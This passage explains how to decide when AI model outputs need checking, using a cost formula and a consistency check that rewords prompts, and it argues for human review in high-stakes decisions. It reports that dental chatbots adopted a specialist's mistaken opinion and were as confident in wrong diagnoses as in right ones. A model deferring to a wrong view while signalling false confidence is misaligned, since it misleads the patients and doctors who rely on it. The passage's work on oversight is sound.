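How much instability is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would notice it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average error rate can be misleading.

A model that is easily swayed can still suggest headlines, sort routine messages or list possible diagnoses for a doctor to consider, because a person can easily discard a bad suggestion. It can also write code or do calculations if a program checks the results. It should not decide alone on a diagnosis, a loan, a job application or a prison sentence, where a mistake can do serious harm and may never be discovered.

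A simple calculation helps with cases in between. If a model is wrong with probability p, a check catches a share s of its mistakes, and each mistake costs L, then checking every answer is worthwhile when

p × s × L

is greater than the cost of a check. With an error rate of 10% and a $20 check that catches half the mistakes, this is true whenever a mistake costs more than $400. Checks are also more valuable when the person who writes the prompt benefits from a particular answer, since the error rate in a neutral test will then be too low.

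One easy check is to ask the model again without the expert's opinion, or with the figures worded the other way, and pass the case to a person if the answer changes. This will miss any error that doesn't depend on the opinion or the wording. The model's confidence is a less reliable signal. When the prompt included a specialist's mistaken opinion, the dental chatbots that Geduk and colleagues tested were about as confident in their wrong diagnoses as in their right ones.

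The same cues can sway a person who reviews the case, so the reviewer should see the facts in both wordings and form a view before reading the model's answer.
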